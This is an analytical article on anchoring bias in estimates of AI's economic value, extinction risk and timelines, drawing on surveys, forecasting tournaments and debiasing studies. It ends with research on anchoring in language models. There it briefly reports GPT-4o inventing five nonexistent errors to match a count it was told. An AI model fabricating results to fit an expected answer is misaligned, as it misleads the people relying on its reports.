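| $200 billion | $50 billion | $100 billion | +$50 billion |
| $400 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion | 0 |
| $4.4 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $100 billion | −$1 trillion |

The middle row is the switching value, the value of an input at which the analysis changes its verdict. An analyst who calculates it no longer needs a precise estimate of AI's benefit, only a judgment about whether the benefit is above or below $400 billion a year. (Posing the question that way could itself make $400 billion an anchor.)

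The $4.4 trillion in the last row, the top of McKinsey's range, overstates the rule's cost because it assumes full adoption. A delay at the start removes the first months of use, when few companies have adopted the technology. If the annual benefit climbs in a straight line from zero to $4.4 trillion over ten years, the first three months are worth about $14 billion in total, compared with $1.1 trillion at full adoption. Older AI systems would also stay in use during the delay, so only the improvement over them is lost.

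The loss could be far larger than $14 billion. If the rule delays the whole schedule and adoption never catches up, the economy is $110 billion a year behind for the entire ten-year climb. The loss then totals $1.1 trillion after all, or roughly $760 billion in present value at an 8 percent discount rate, and the rule fails the cost-benefit test. The rule passes if adoption fully catches up within about a year.

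The analysis therefore depends mainly on how long the delay's effects last, which can't be inferred from a headline number for the mature market. Catching up is plausible if developers keep improving their systems and customers keep preparing while they wait, but much less plausible if the rule stops development itself.

### Large figures for harm

The $10 trillion loss in the example is also a single large figure, and a larger one would reverse the result. The Stanford economist Charles Jones considered the extreme case in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). When US agencies evaluate safety rules, they value preventing one death at around $10 million, based on what people pay or give up to avoid small risks. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US GDP per person. If the danger is spread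 over two decades, spending 5 percent of GDP a year to remove it could be justified.

Jones also built a model that allows for spending that only partly works. Under most of the assumptions he tried, it was worth spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year, or about $300 billion in the United States, even with no value placed on future generations. For comparison, he points out that the country gave up about 4 percent of GDP in 2020 to deal with a Covid-19 mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

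In the delay example, Jones's valuation makes a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of death worth $34 trillion for 340 million Americans. The switching value becomes $136 trillion a year, more than the world's annual output, so the rule passes even if the benefit of AI is $4.4 trillion a year.

So an analyst can make the same rule pass or fail by choosing which large number to use. The figure for harm is also weak, because it takes what people pay to avoid risks of perhaps one in ten thousand and applies that rate to a risk a hundred times larger, when most people could not pay that much out of a year's income. It depends on an estimate of how much the rule lowers existential risk, and nobody can measure a change of one percentage point. If the true reduction were a thousandth of a point, the $34 trillion would fall to $34 billion.

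Jones's earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), weighs economic growth against the risk of extinction. In one of his examples, AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent risk of extinction each year. If every doubling of income is equally valuable, people should keep using AI for about 40 years, by which time they would be 55 times richer and have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster as people get richer, they should stop after four or five years, with a total risk of about 4 percent. The growth figure is the same in both cases, but the answer depends on how much people who are already well off gain from more money, which can't be learned from an estimate of AI's market. Jones also found that people should accept considerably more risk if AI would lower death rates from other causes.

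### Surveys that price public goods

Many things that governments protect have no market price, so economists sometimes ask people what they would pay for them. Anchoring is well documented in these surveys, including one about cleaning up Toronto's lakes. Green, Jacowitz, Kahneman and McFadden (1998) asked visitors to a San Francisco science museum how much they would pay each year to save 50,000 seabirds from small oil spills. Before answering, some visitors said whether they would pay a particular amount.

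| Amount mentioned first | Average contribution |
|---|---|
| None | $64 |
| $5 | $20 |
| $400 | $143 |

The anchoring index is $123 ÷ $395, or 0.31. Measured against the group that saw no amount, the low anchor had a stronger effect (an index of 0.75) than the high one (0.24). But the high anchor still more than doubled the average, so an analyst who multiplied that average by the number of households would have more than doubled the estimated value of the birds.

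In 1993 a panel of economists advising the US government recommended asking people to vote yes or no on a program at a stated price, because voting is more familiar than naming a sum. The stated price gives every respondent an anchor. Green and colleagues found that more people said yes to a high price than would have named a sum that large unprompted. A survey on what people would pay to make AI safer would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse, since respondents know even less about what AI safety should cost.

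### Official corrections for optimism

For more than two decades, the British Treasury has instructed analysts to correct for optimism bias, the tendency to underestimate costs and delays and overestimate benefits. Its guidance drew on the consultancy Mott MacDonald's 2002 review of 50 large public projects. Analysts start by raising the estimated capital cost by up to 24 percent for a standard building, and by up to 200 percent for projects that develop new equipment or software. They can reduce the adjustment as they show that they have dealt with particular risks.

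The standard percentages are for costs and construction times. For benefits, where the evidence is thinner, the guidance recommends calculating switching values, which show how far the benefits could fall short before the project stopped being worthwhile. This method suits AI programs well and would have been useful for the £47 billion figure, since a plan costing £2 billion a year would need to cause less than a twentieth of that gain to pay for itself.

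Reference-class forecasting, a method the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg developed from ideas of Kahneman and Tversky, adjusts a new forecast according to how the results of similar past projects differed from their forecasts. In 2004 Flyvbjerg's figures for British rail projects implied adding 40 percent to the estimated cost for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57 percent for an 80 percent chance. For a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, these additions raised the base estimate of £255 million to £357 million and £400 million respectively.

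Reference class forecasting counters anchoring by starting from the outcomes of similar past projects instead of the promoter's number. No such record exists for transformative AI, but analysts could replace the assumption of full adoption with evidence from narrower comparisons, such as how long companies took to adopt earlier business software.

These corrections were designed for projects that somebody wants to build. Applying them mechanically to a regulation would raise its estimated cost, making an inflated estimate like the €31 billion even larger. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared forecasts with results for 28 regulations, most of them American, and found that the total cost had been overestimated for 14 and underestimated for only 3. Estimates of the cost per unit were often accurate or erred about equally in both directions. The bigger errors were in how much change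 the regulations would bring about, so forecasters may have overestimated the benefits too. Similarly, the largest part of the gap between the €31 billion and €4.4 billion estimates for the AI Act came from the number of AI systems that the law would cover.

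## Are expert forecasts about AI anchored?

Officials who distrust a promoter's figure can ask experts for a forecast, but experts also see numbers that could anchor them. These include published estimates and numbers in the survey's own examples, charts and answer format. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned AI experts to see a high or a low figure before making a forecast. The evidence comes instead from members of the public, surveys that varied their wording, and the record of past forecasts.

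### Extinction risk in percentages and in odds

The largest known shift in an AI forecast came from a public survey. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and other dangers. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 6 percent among specialists and 1 percent among superforecasters.

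For comparison, the institute asked 912 college graduates similar questions. It later asked the same group again, but first showed them ten events with their probabilities and then had them fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The events included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

| Median estimate for 2100 | As a percentage | As odds, with comparison events |
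|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The first estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. At the $10 million per life that US agencies use, removing the AI risk would be worth $200,000 to each person under the original estimate and about 33 cents under the reduced one.

The answer format and the comparison events changed together, so the result can't show which mattered. Either change could plausibly have a large effect. Someone who believes the risk is 1 in 15 million has to write 0.0000067 percent in the first format, and many people would round up to 1 percent or never consider such a small number. The comparison events are anchors under the wide definition, but people also learn from them what small probabilities look like. People were also answering for the second time,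 and no control group repeated the original question.

One reader of the announcement suggested separating the two effects by adding two groups. One group would see the rare events as percentages, and the other would see odds for common events, such as a 1-in-6 roll of a die. Together with the two original formats, this would make four groups, which is enough to estimate each effect.

Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described a partial follow-up in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability that remained. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list. In that case the list determined the number they gave, but not how worried they were. This resembles Frederick and Mochon's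 theory that an anchor can change the number people use without changing how they picture what they are estimating.

Karger also recalled an interview with Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. Khan called herself an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction, but put the chance at about 15 percent.

The survey is strong evidence that the public's estimates of extinction risk depend on how researchers ask the question. It doesn't show that 1 in 15 million is the better estimate, since a list of very rare events could make answers too low, just as a percentage scale could make them too high.

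### Whether experts would react the same way

An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants because most of the specialists already had opinions about these risks and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

The tournament's results give this some support. Superforecasters' median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.0001 percent, or 1 in a million, so they gave tiny numbers even in a percentage format. Their median for 2100 was 0.38 percent, and the AI specialists' was 3 percent.

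A much smaller effect could still matter. If the format inflated the specialists' answers by a factor of 100, correcting for it would lower their 3 percent to 0.03 percent. In September 2024 Karger said the institute had not yet tried the second format on specialists or superforecasters, and no such test seems to have appeared since.

Experts seem hard to move with other people's numbers. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the tournament, with prizes for good arguments, did not materially change the views of either the specialists or the superforecasters. The specialists' median forecast of the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 fell from 6 to 3 percent, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent. The gap shrank by about half in percentage points, but the specialists'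 median was still about eight times as high.

Kestin and Soares (2026) found a similar result in a smaller study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which surveyed people before and after a Harvard talk on AI risk. Of 15 people who knew little about the subject, nine gave a higher estimate of the risk afterward. Of ten self-described experts, eight gave the same estimate and two gave a lower one. The audience heard arguments as well as numbers, so this is a study of persuasion rather than anchoring.

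Experts who resist new numbers may still have anchored on an old one, as people did with the first price they saw in Ariely and colleagues' noise experiment. The tournament's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5 percent. The specialists' final median of 3 percent was close to that, but the superforecasters saw the same list and ended up far below it. The tournament had no comparison group that didn't see the list, so we can't tell how much it influenced either group.

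### Dates for advanced AI

Surveys of AI researchers provide better evidence about experts because some surveys randomly assigned respondents different versions of a question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by the research group AI Impacts. Some respondents named the year by which an event would have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of happening. Others gave the probability that it would happen within a fixed number of years, and their answers implied later dates.

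Someone with a settled view who names 2045 as the year with a 50 percent chance should also say 50 percent when asked about 2045. The mismatch shows that many researchers worked out their answers on the spot, which is when anchors tend to have the most influence. But it isn't a clean test of anchoring, because the two versions of the question give people different tasks as well as different numbers.

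The choice between "tasks" and "occupations" made a much larger difference. One group estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. Another group estimated the same for every occupation, and their combined forecast did not reach 50 percent until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see why the second milestone should come 69 years after the first.

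The order of the survey's questions is one reason to suspect anchoring here. Respondents in the occupations group first dated the automation of several particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last. A distant date for that job could have anchored their answer to the final question. Considering that job first could also have been useful preparation, since thinking about hard cases is a sensible way to estimate when the last job will be automated. The wording may have mattered too, if "occupation" made people think of employers, customs and laws.

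Wording also affected the same survey's estimates of extinction risk. Researchers gave a median of 5 percent for AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power. A separate group gave a median of 10 percent for the same outcome caused by people's inability to control AI, although the outcome can't be more likely to happen from one cause than from any cause.

These dates are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still vary the question format. For example, *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) gave respondents either fixed dates or fixed probabilities when asking about AI consciousness.

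*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports newer forecasts, which the Forecasting Research Institute collected in April and May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the institute's panel would agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

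People can easily drop the condition when they repeat the 2050 date. With an 80 percent chance of AGI this century, the overall chance reaches 50 percent only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). The experts put the conditional chance at 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50 percent around 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from different questions.

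The superforecasters' estimate of 2047 happens to match the AI Impacts result for tasks. But the two surveys covered different people and different milestones, so the match doesn't show that expectations have stayed the same since 2023 or that 2047 has become an anchor.

### Forecasts of economic growth

Growth forecasts bear more directly on AI's value. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents forecast US economic growth overall, and then in three scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks.

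| Median forecast of yearly US growth | Overall, 2025–2029 | Overall, 2045–2049 | Rapid AI progress, 2025–2029 | Rapid AI progress, 2045–2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

The overall median forecasts are similar, but individual forecasters were much less certain than the medians suggest. Assuming rapid AI progress, economists typically gave a 10 percent chance that growth in the late 2040s would be below 1 percent and a 10 percent chance that it would be above 7 percent. The same range for AI experts was 2.3 to 9.3 percent. Forecasters disagreed about growth by 2030 mainly because they disagreed about how a given level of AI would affect the economy, and very little because they expected different levels of AI.

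Before answering the growth question, respondents saw a chart of past growth that ended at 2.4 percent. They also saw an example of how to calculate an annual average, which used growth of 2.5 percent in one year and 2.9 percent in the next. The median forecast for 2025–2029 was exactly 2.5 percent in three of the four groups. The question did not quote any published estimate of AI's effect, though many of the economists presumably knew some, including Acemoglu's low one.

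The match may be a sign of anchoring, but a careful forecaster might have given 2.5 percent without seeing the survey's chart and example. That figure is close to the recent average and about half a percentage point above most official and private forecasts. The survey gave every respondent the same chart and example, so there is no comparison group that didn't see them.

The question about the pace of AI progress had a more obvious anchor. Before answering, respondents read what an earlier panel had said.

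| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier panel's average, which respondents saw | 29.8% | 47.9% | 22.3% |
| Economists' average answer | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

The economists' forecast for moderate progress was very close to the earlier figure, but their other two forecasts were not, so they can't simply have copied the list. The two rows also measure different things. The earlier panel predicted what share of experts would choose each scenario in 2030, while the new respondents gave the probability that each scenario would be the most popular choice. If people expect 48 percent of experts to choose the moderate scenario, they should usually give it more than a 48 percent chance of being the most popular. A respondent who treated the two percentages as equivalent would have anchored on a number for the wrong quantity. The two are easy to confuse, and comments on the Forecasting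 Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute revised its own report on the earlier panel after an error in interpreting this type of question.

### Ordinary growth as a low anchor

Most of the numbers that might influence estimates of AI's value are very high, but the recent growth rate could be a low anchor. In *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), a superforecaster who took part in the survey argues that the forecasts were low partly because participants anchored too heavily on the most familiar historical growth rates. In a related survey, the same person had forecast growth of 32 percent a year from 2030 to 2050. At that rate, the US economy would grow to nearly 260 times its size in 20 years, compared with 1.6 times at 2.5 percent a year.

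A forecast that differs this much from the others isn't evidence that they are anchored. Starting from past growth is usually good practice, as in reference-class forecasting. US growth has stayed within a fairly narrow range through electrification, cars and computers. The economists gave reasons for expecting growth to stay in that range, most often that companies take decades to adopt a new technology fully. They also mentioned an aging population and shortages of energy and chips.

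Those reasons are weaker if AI can do most human work, because past growth depended on a workforce that expanded slowly. Someone who accepts the rapid scenario but still forecasts 3.5 percent growth may have adjusted too little from 2.5 percent. The survey's design could have encouraged this, since it asked for the overall forecast first and people's own answers can anchor their next ones. But they may believe that regulation, slow adoption or a shortage of something AI can't supply will limit growth. The forecast alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

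An experiment could test whether expert forecasts about AI are anchored. Researchers might randomly show some economists a chart of US growth since 1980 and others a chart of world output over thousands of years, in which growth has sped up dramatically. Both charts are accurate. If the second group gave much higher forecasts, the choice of history would clearly be affecting the answers, though which history is more relevant would still be a matter of judgment.

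### Looking for anchoring in past forecasts

Economists can look for anchoring without an experiment when forecasters predict the same quantity many times. In *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, Campbell and Sharpe (2009) tested whether professional forecasts of monthly US economic statistics stayed too close to the values of the previous few months.

Suppose the economy has recently added 100,000 jobs a month, and forecasters have good reason to expect 200,000 next month. If they anchor on the recent average by giving it a quarter of the weight, they will publish a forecast of 175,000. On average, the true number will be 25,000 higher. When they expect a fall, the true number will tend to be lower than the forecast. Forecasters who don't anchor will also make errors, but their errors won't depend on how far the forecast is from recent values.

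Campbell and Sharpe found the pattern that anchoring predicts for most of the statistics they examined. They also found that bond prices responded only to the part of each surprise that this pattern couldn't predict. Traders apparently corrected for the forecasters' bias, so biased forecasts don't necessarily produce biased prices.

In *Irrationality or Efficiency of Macroeconomic Survey Forecasts?*, Hess and Orbe (2013) disputed the finding, arguing that the apparent bias was a statistical artifact because the test leaves out much of the information analysts use. If forecasters were anchored, correcting for the bias should make their forecasts more accurate, but Hess and Orbe found that it did not.

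Averaging can also make a group look anchored when none of its members are. Suppose last month's figure was 100 and each of 50 analysts has independent but unreliable evidence that the next will be about 110. Each analyst moves only halfway, which is reasonable given how unreliable their own evidence is, so the average forecast is 105. But the 50 pieces of evidence are far more reliable together than any one of them, so the best combined forecast would be close to 110.

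This could also affect surveys about AI. A median growth forecast of 2.5 percent might be too close to past growth even if no single economist is biased. The problem would be smaller if the economists rely mostly on the same public evidence, as they probably do.

Nobody can yet apply Campbell and Sharpe's test to forecasts of growth in the 2040s. The test requires many forecasts with known outcomes, and AI forecasts of that kind are only starting to accumulate.

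### Where forecasters underestimated AI

Some of the forecasts that can now be checked were large underestimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025, and finds that specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and specialists 8.6 percent.

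Experts also misjudged the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete with 80 percent reliability. The research organization METR measures this length by how long the tasks take skilled people. When the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey began, the best result was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Within three weeks, METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

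The experts may have extended a published trend instead of anchoring on the latest score of 1.5 hours. Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which was the long-run trend that METR had reported in 2025. The trend then sped up, and in November 2026 METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, though that figure is for tasks that AI completes half the time.

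Underestimates are especially weak evidence of anchoring when a quantity nearly always rises. Monthly job figures go up and down, so a forecaster who anchors on recent values will be too low in some months and too high in others, a pattern that is hard to explain in any other way. AI test scores mostly go up, so an underestimate could come from anchoring on the latest score, but also from expecting investment to fall, doubting that current methods would keep working, or not knowing what developers were about to release.

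The misses are also not independent. If one unexpected acceleration made AI better at mathematics, programming and much else, a dozen underestimates may all come from the same mistake. Forecasters have overestimated progress too. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years.

Repeated forecasts by the same people may eventually provide better evidence. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters how important AI would be by 2040. On its scale, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. They may have held on to their earlier answers, or they may have thought nine months of progress roughly matched their expectations.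 If their forecasts keep rising in small steps, that would suggest they are adjusting too slowly, because a forecaster who has taken all available evidence into account should be as likely to revise down as up.

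## Which ways of asking for an estimate reduce anchoring?

People who ask experts to estimate AI's value can choose the wording, order and response scale of their questions, though they can't control which numbers the experts have already seen. Reviewers disagree about how much these choices help. *A Guide to the Literature on Anchoring* calls anchoring resistant to interventions, whereas Schley and Weingarten found that it was weaker in studies that tried to counter it. The table ranks methods by how good the evidence is that they reduce anchoring in people.

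| Method | Main evidence | Effect on anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating before seeing the figure | Groups that see no number, the baseline in most experiments | Prevents it in the first estimate, but not in later revisions |
| Listing reasons the figure is wrong | Randomized tests with 60 car experts and 31 students | Cut the gap by two-thirds in the first test, but not reliably in the second |
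| Training | 238 people tested before and after | Medium to large reduction, but with no untrained group for comparison |
| Pooling independent estimates | Statistical theory and a group experiment with 600 people | Cancels individual errors, but not the effect of an anchor everyone saw |
| Breaking the quantity into parts, asking for ranges, showing several anchors | Apparently no direct test | Unknown |
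| Warnings | Randomized test with 408 students | Strong anchoring remained after all seven warnings |

### Estimating before seeing the figure

Asking people to write down their estimate before they see a number prevents that number from influencing it. Showing the number first and separating it from the question is a poor substitute. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a page break between the anchor and the estimate had little or no effect on anchoring.

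Most people who work on AI have already seen several headline numbers, so writing down an estimate now can protect them only from the next one. They may revise their estimate when they see it, which is reasonable if the number is informative, and the written record will show how large the revision was. Someone who goes from $1 trillion to $4 trillion after reading about a $30 trillion market has to justify a fourfold increase. No study seems to have measured how much writing down a first estimate reduces later anchoring, and that estimate could itself become an anchor that makes people slow to accept good evidence.

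### Listing reasons the figure is wrong

In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) ran their main test on 60 mechanics and dealers in German garages and car dealerships. An experimenter showed each expert a ten-year-old Opel, said it should sell for either about 2,800 or about 5,000 marks, and asked whether that was too high or too low. The experimenter then asked for the expert's own estimate. Before half of the experts gave their estimates, the experimenter also said that a friend had called the figure too high (or too low) and asked what counted against it.

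| | Average after 2,800 marks | Average after 5,000 marks | Gap | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons | 2,520 | 3,563 | 1,043 | 0.47 |
| Reasons against the figure | 2,783 | 3,130 | 347 | 0.16 |

Each average comes from only 15 people, though the difference between the two gaps is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.04). The result is harder to interpret because experts may have responded to the friend's opinion as well as to their own reasons.

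The second experiment raises a larger doubt, because listing reasons did not reliably shrink the gap between the anchored groups. Thirty-one students estimated how likely it was that Chancellor Helmut Kohl would win the next German election and that Oskar Lafontaine would be nominated to run. They first compared each probability with 20 or 80 percent, after being told that these numbers were random. Some then listed three reasons why the event would happen, others listed three reasons why it wouldn't, and the rest listed none. The reasons shifted estimates in the expected direction, but by about the same amount after either anchor.

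Listing reasons may therefore offset the effect of anchoring without reducing anchoring itself. In the car experiment, people who heard the high price argued for a lower one and people who heard the low price argued for a higher one, which would narrow the gap even if anchoring were as strong as before. Asking staff why $30 trillion is too high would probably lower everyone's estimates, even those of people who had ignored the figure. That makes sense when a seller's number has probably raised most of the estimates, but it could make a well-founded estimate too low.

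### Training

In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge and colleagues (2015) tested training that a US intelligence research agency funded with its analysts in mind. They randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to watch a 30-minute video about anchoring and two other biases or play a detective game that took about an hour. The game also gave players feedback on their own mistakes.

Both groups took a test of anchoring before and immediately after the training, and 192 of the 238 participants took another 12 weeks later. Immediately after the training, anchoring had fallen by a *d* of 0.70 for the game and 0.80 for the video. After 12 weeks, the reductions were 0.63 and 0.66. The game worked better than the video for some other biases but not for anchoring, so personal feedback may add little to training against anchoring.

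Without an untrained group, nobody can tell how much of this improvement came from the training. People may do better on a second test because they recognize the type of question, or because they have just learned what the researchers are looking for. The anchoring test's reliability was only 0.52 to 0.62, below the usual minimum of 0.7, though this is more likely to hide an improvement than to create one. Sellier and colleagues (2019) tested a similar game under more realistic conditions, with business students who did not know that a course assignment was part of the study. But that game targeted confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's existing beliefs, rather than anchoring.

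### Pooling independent estimates

Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel out. Suppose 25 forecasters estimate AI revenue, and their errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of only 0.1. But if all 25 first read the same headline and it raised their estimates by 0.3, the average is still 0.3 too high, or about double what it should be, and adding more forecasters who read the headline won't reduce that error.

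Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues (2026), in *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition*, tested the difference between private and shared errors. They asked 600 people, in groups of four, to estimate a room's temperature over 25 rounds on an unfamiliar scale from 50 to 250. Everyone saw a thermometer that was always right but had been told it might be wrong. From the second round on, participants also saw each other's previous estimates.

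In some groups, the software altered these estimates separately for each person who saw them. In others, it altered each estimate once and showed everyone the same wrong number. The alterations were equally large in both cases, at most 5 units in either direction, but groups that saw the same errors spent more rounds in close agreement on a wrong temperature. This happened because the participants followed the same errors, not because they followed their peers more closely.

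Quoting $30 trillion in a meeting invitation could similarly anchor a committee's estimates. The organizer should collect written estimates before circulating any figure and before members hear each other's answers.

People can also average several estimates of their own. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) reports that earlier studies found this can improve accuracy. But someone whose first estimate is anchored will probably repeat some of the error in the second.

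### Parts, ranges and several anchors

Breaking a quantity into parts could reduce anchoring because each part has a different unit from the headline number, and anchors tend to affect quantities of a different kind less. For example, a reader who has to estimate what share of office work AI will do can't just adjust a headline figure of $30 trillion downward. No one seems to have tested whether breaking a quantity into parts reduces anchoring in people.

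*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on four AI models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Telling the models to split an event into parts, or to make a Fermi estimate (a chain of rough guesses multiplied together), did not reliably change the accuracy of their forecasts. The forecasts were probabilities for yes-or-no questions, so the result has little bearing on estimates of a market's size.

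Asking for a range makes people consider values far from the headline number, but the first value they give can become an anchor for the others. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people who start from a best guess adjust too little to reach very low or very high values, which makes the range too narrow. People who start with the high end may give a higher middle estimate. An organization can check for this by randomly varying which value it asks for first. Researchers have also asked people for full probability distributions, but mainly to reduce overconfidence.

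Response scales can also suggest an answer. A form that offers "under $1 trillion", "$1–10 trillion", "$10–30 trillion" and "over $30 trillion" implies that most reasonable answers fall between $1 trillion and $30 trillion. The public's estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of several hundred thousand when researchers changed the answer format and added comparison events. An empty box with a stated unit and date at least doesn't give respondents a figure to anchor on.

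There is even less evidence for showing several anchors. In a footnote to *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (1996), Wilson, Houston and colleagues speculated that two competing numbers in memory might weaken anchoring. A forum post, *Anchoring and Adjustment*, recommends briefly considering a number that is clearly wrong in the opposite direction. Neither tested the method. The choice of numbers would also matter a lot, since a list of $4.4 trillion, $15.7 trillion and $30 trillion may look balanced even though it contains nothing low and mixes three different quantities.

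### Warnings

The most obvious remedy is to tell people about anchoring, and Wilson and colleagues tested it. They asked 408 students at the University of Virginia how many physicians the local phone book listed. Students who saw no anchor guessed 219 on average. The others first copied an ID number and said whether it was higher or lower than the number of physicians. Seven groups of these students also received a warning, which varied in form or timing.

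Some warnings explained that having a large number in mind raises people's estimates and asked students to avoid this. Groups that received such a warning before comparing the ID number with the number of physicians gave average estimates of 487 to 539, more than twice the control group's. One group received the warning only after answering and could then revise its estimates. Its average fell significantly from 745 but remained well above the control group's.

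None of the warnings made a statistically significant difference compared with the other anchored groups, but each group had only about 45 students, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit. Students seem to have tried to correct their answers, knowing which way to adjust but not how far. When the warning falsely claimed that large numbers lower estimates, the average estimate was 641, significantly higher than in the groups with accurate warnings. Students who said that the ID number had not affected them still averaged 365.

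In a smaller experiment, the same researchers offered dinner for two to the most accurate participant, and this did not reduce anchoring either. A warning takes almost no effort to add, so it is worth including, but it shouldn't replace other precautions.

### AI models as second estimators

A person can get a second estimate in seconds by asking an AI model in a new conversation that doesn't mention the headline number. But models also anchor, some much more than others.

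Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on SynAnchors, a set of questions they built. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, anchored less than the others. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, found no such advantage in newer systems. That study covered seven versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek and Qwen3, with and without reasoning. In five business scenarios, an irrelevant number shifted every model's answers toward it by 11 to 20 percent of the answer scale. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the effect, though Claude rarely used more than a few hundred tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word), even when allowed thousands.

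The largest shifts come from a test of error detection in short passages. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) told models that a passage contained an exact number of errors, which was either two more or two fewer than the true count. This four-error difference shifted the counts reported by GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 3.3 to 3.7 errors on average, but barely affected those reported by Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In one case, GPT-4o was told that a passage with four errors had six. It found one real error and invented five more. But a model that reports six errors after being told there are exactly six may be following instructions, so Yang does not treat the result as proof of anchoring.

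In a November 2026 study, Jhang tested the newest models on 50 factual questions, with anchors that were too high or too low by a factor of 1.5. Each anchor was described as either random or taken from a reliable source. Random anchors had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5, but the much smaller Qwen3-8B almost completely adopted them, with an anchoring index of 0.95 on a logarithmic scale.

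These results offer only limited reassurance about estimates of AI's value. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash could already answer so many of the questions correctly that Jhang dropped the planned formal tests of anchoring on them. A known answer protects models from an anchor, as it does people, but nobody yet knows what AI companies will earn in 2035. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models remained susceptible to anchors when their confidence was low, even if their answers were accurate.

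Prompts that are meant to prevent anchoring have had weak results:

- **Ignoring the number.** Jhang cites a 2026 study by Lou and Sun in which stronger GPT models kept anchoring despite instructions to ignore the anchor or reason step by step.
- **A general warning.** Schoenegger and colleagues added a warning about anchoring to 100 forecasting questions, and the accuracy of their four models did not change. The questions contained no deliberate anchor, so the warning may have had nothing to correct. It did bring forecasts slightly closer to 50 percent.
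- **Restating the numbers.** Kraishan told models to repeat every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but only by about a tenth on average, and chance could explain the result (*p* = 0.057).
- **Asking for five estimates.** In Jhang's study, this lowered Qwen3-8B's index from 0.95 to 0.34, but raised that of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b from 0.04 to 0.20.
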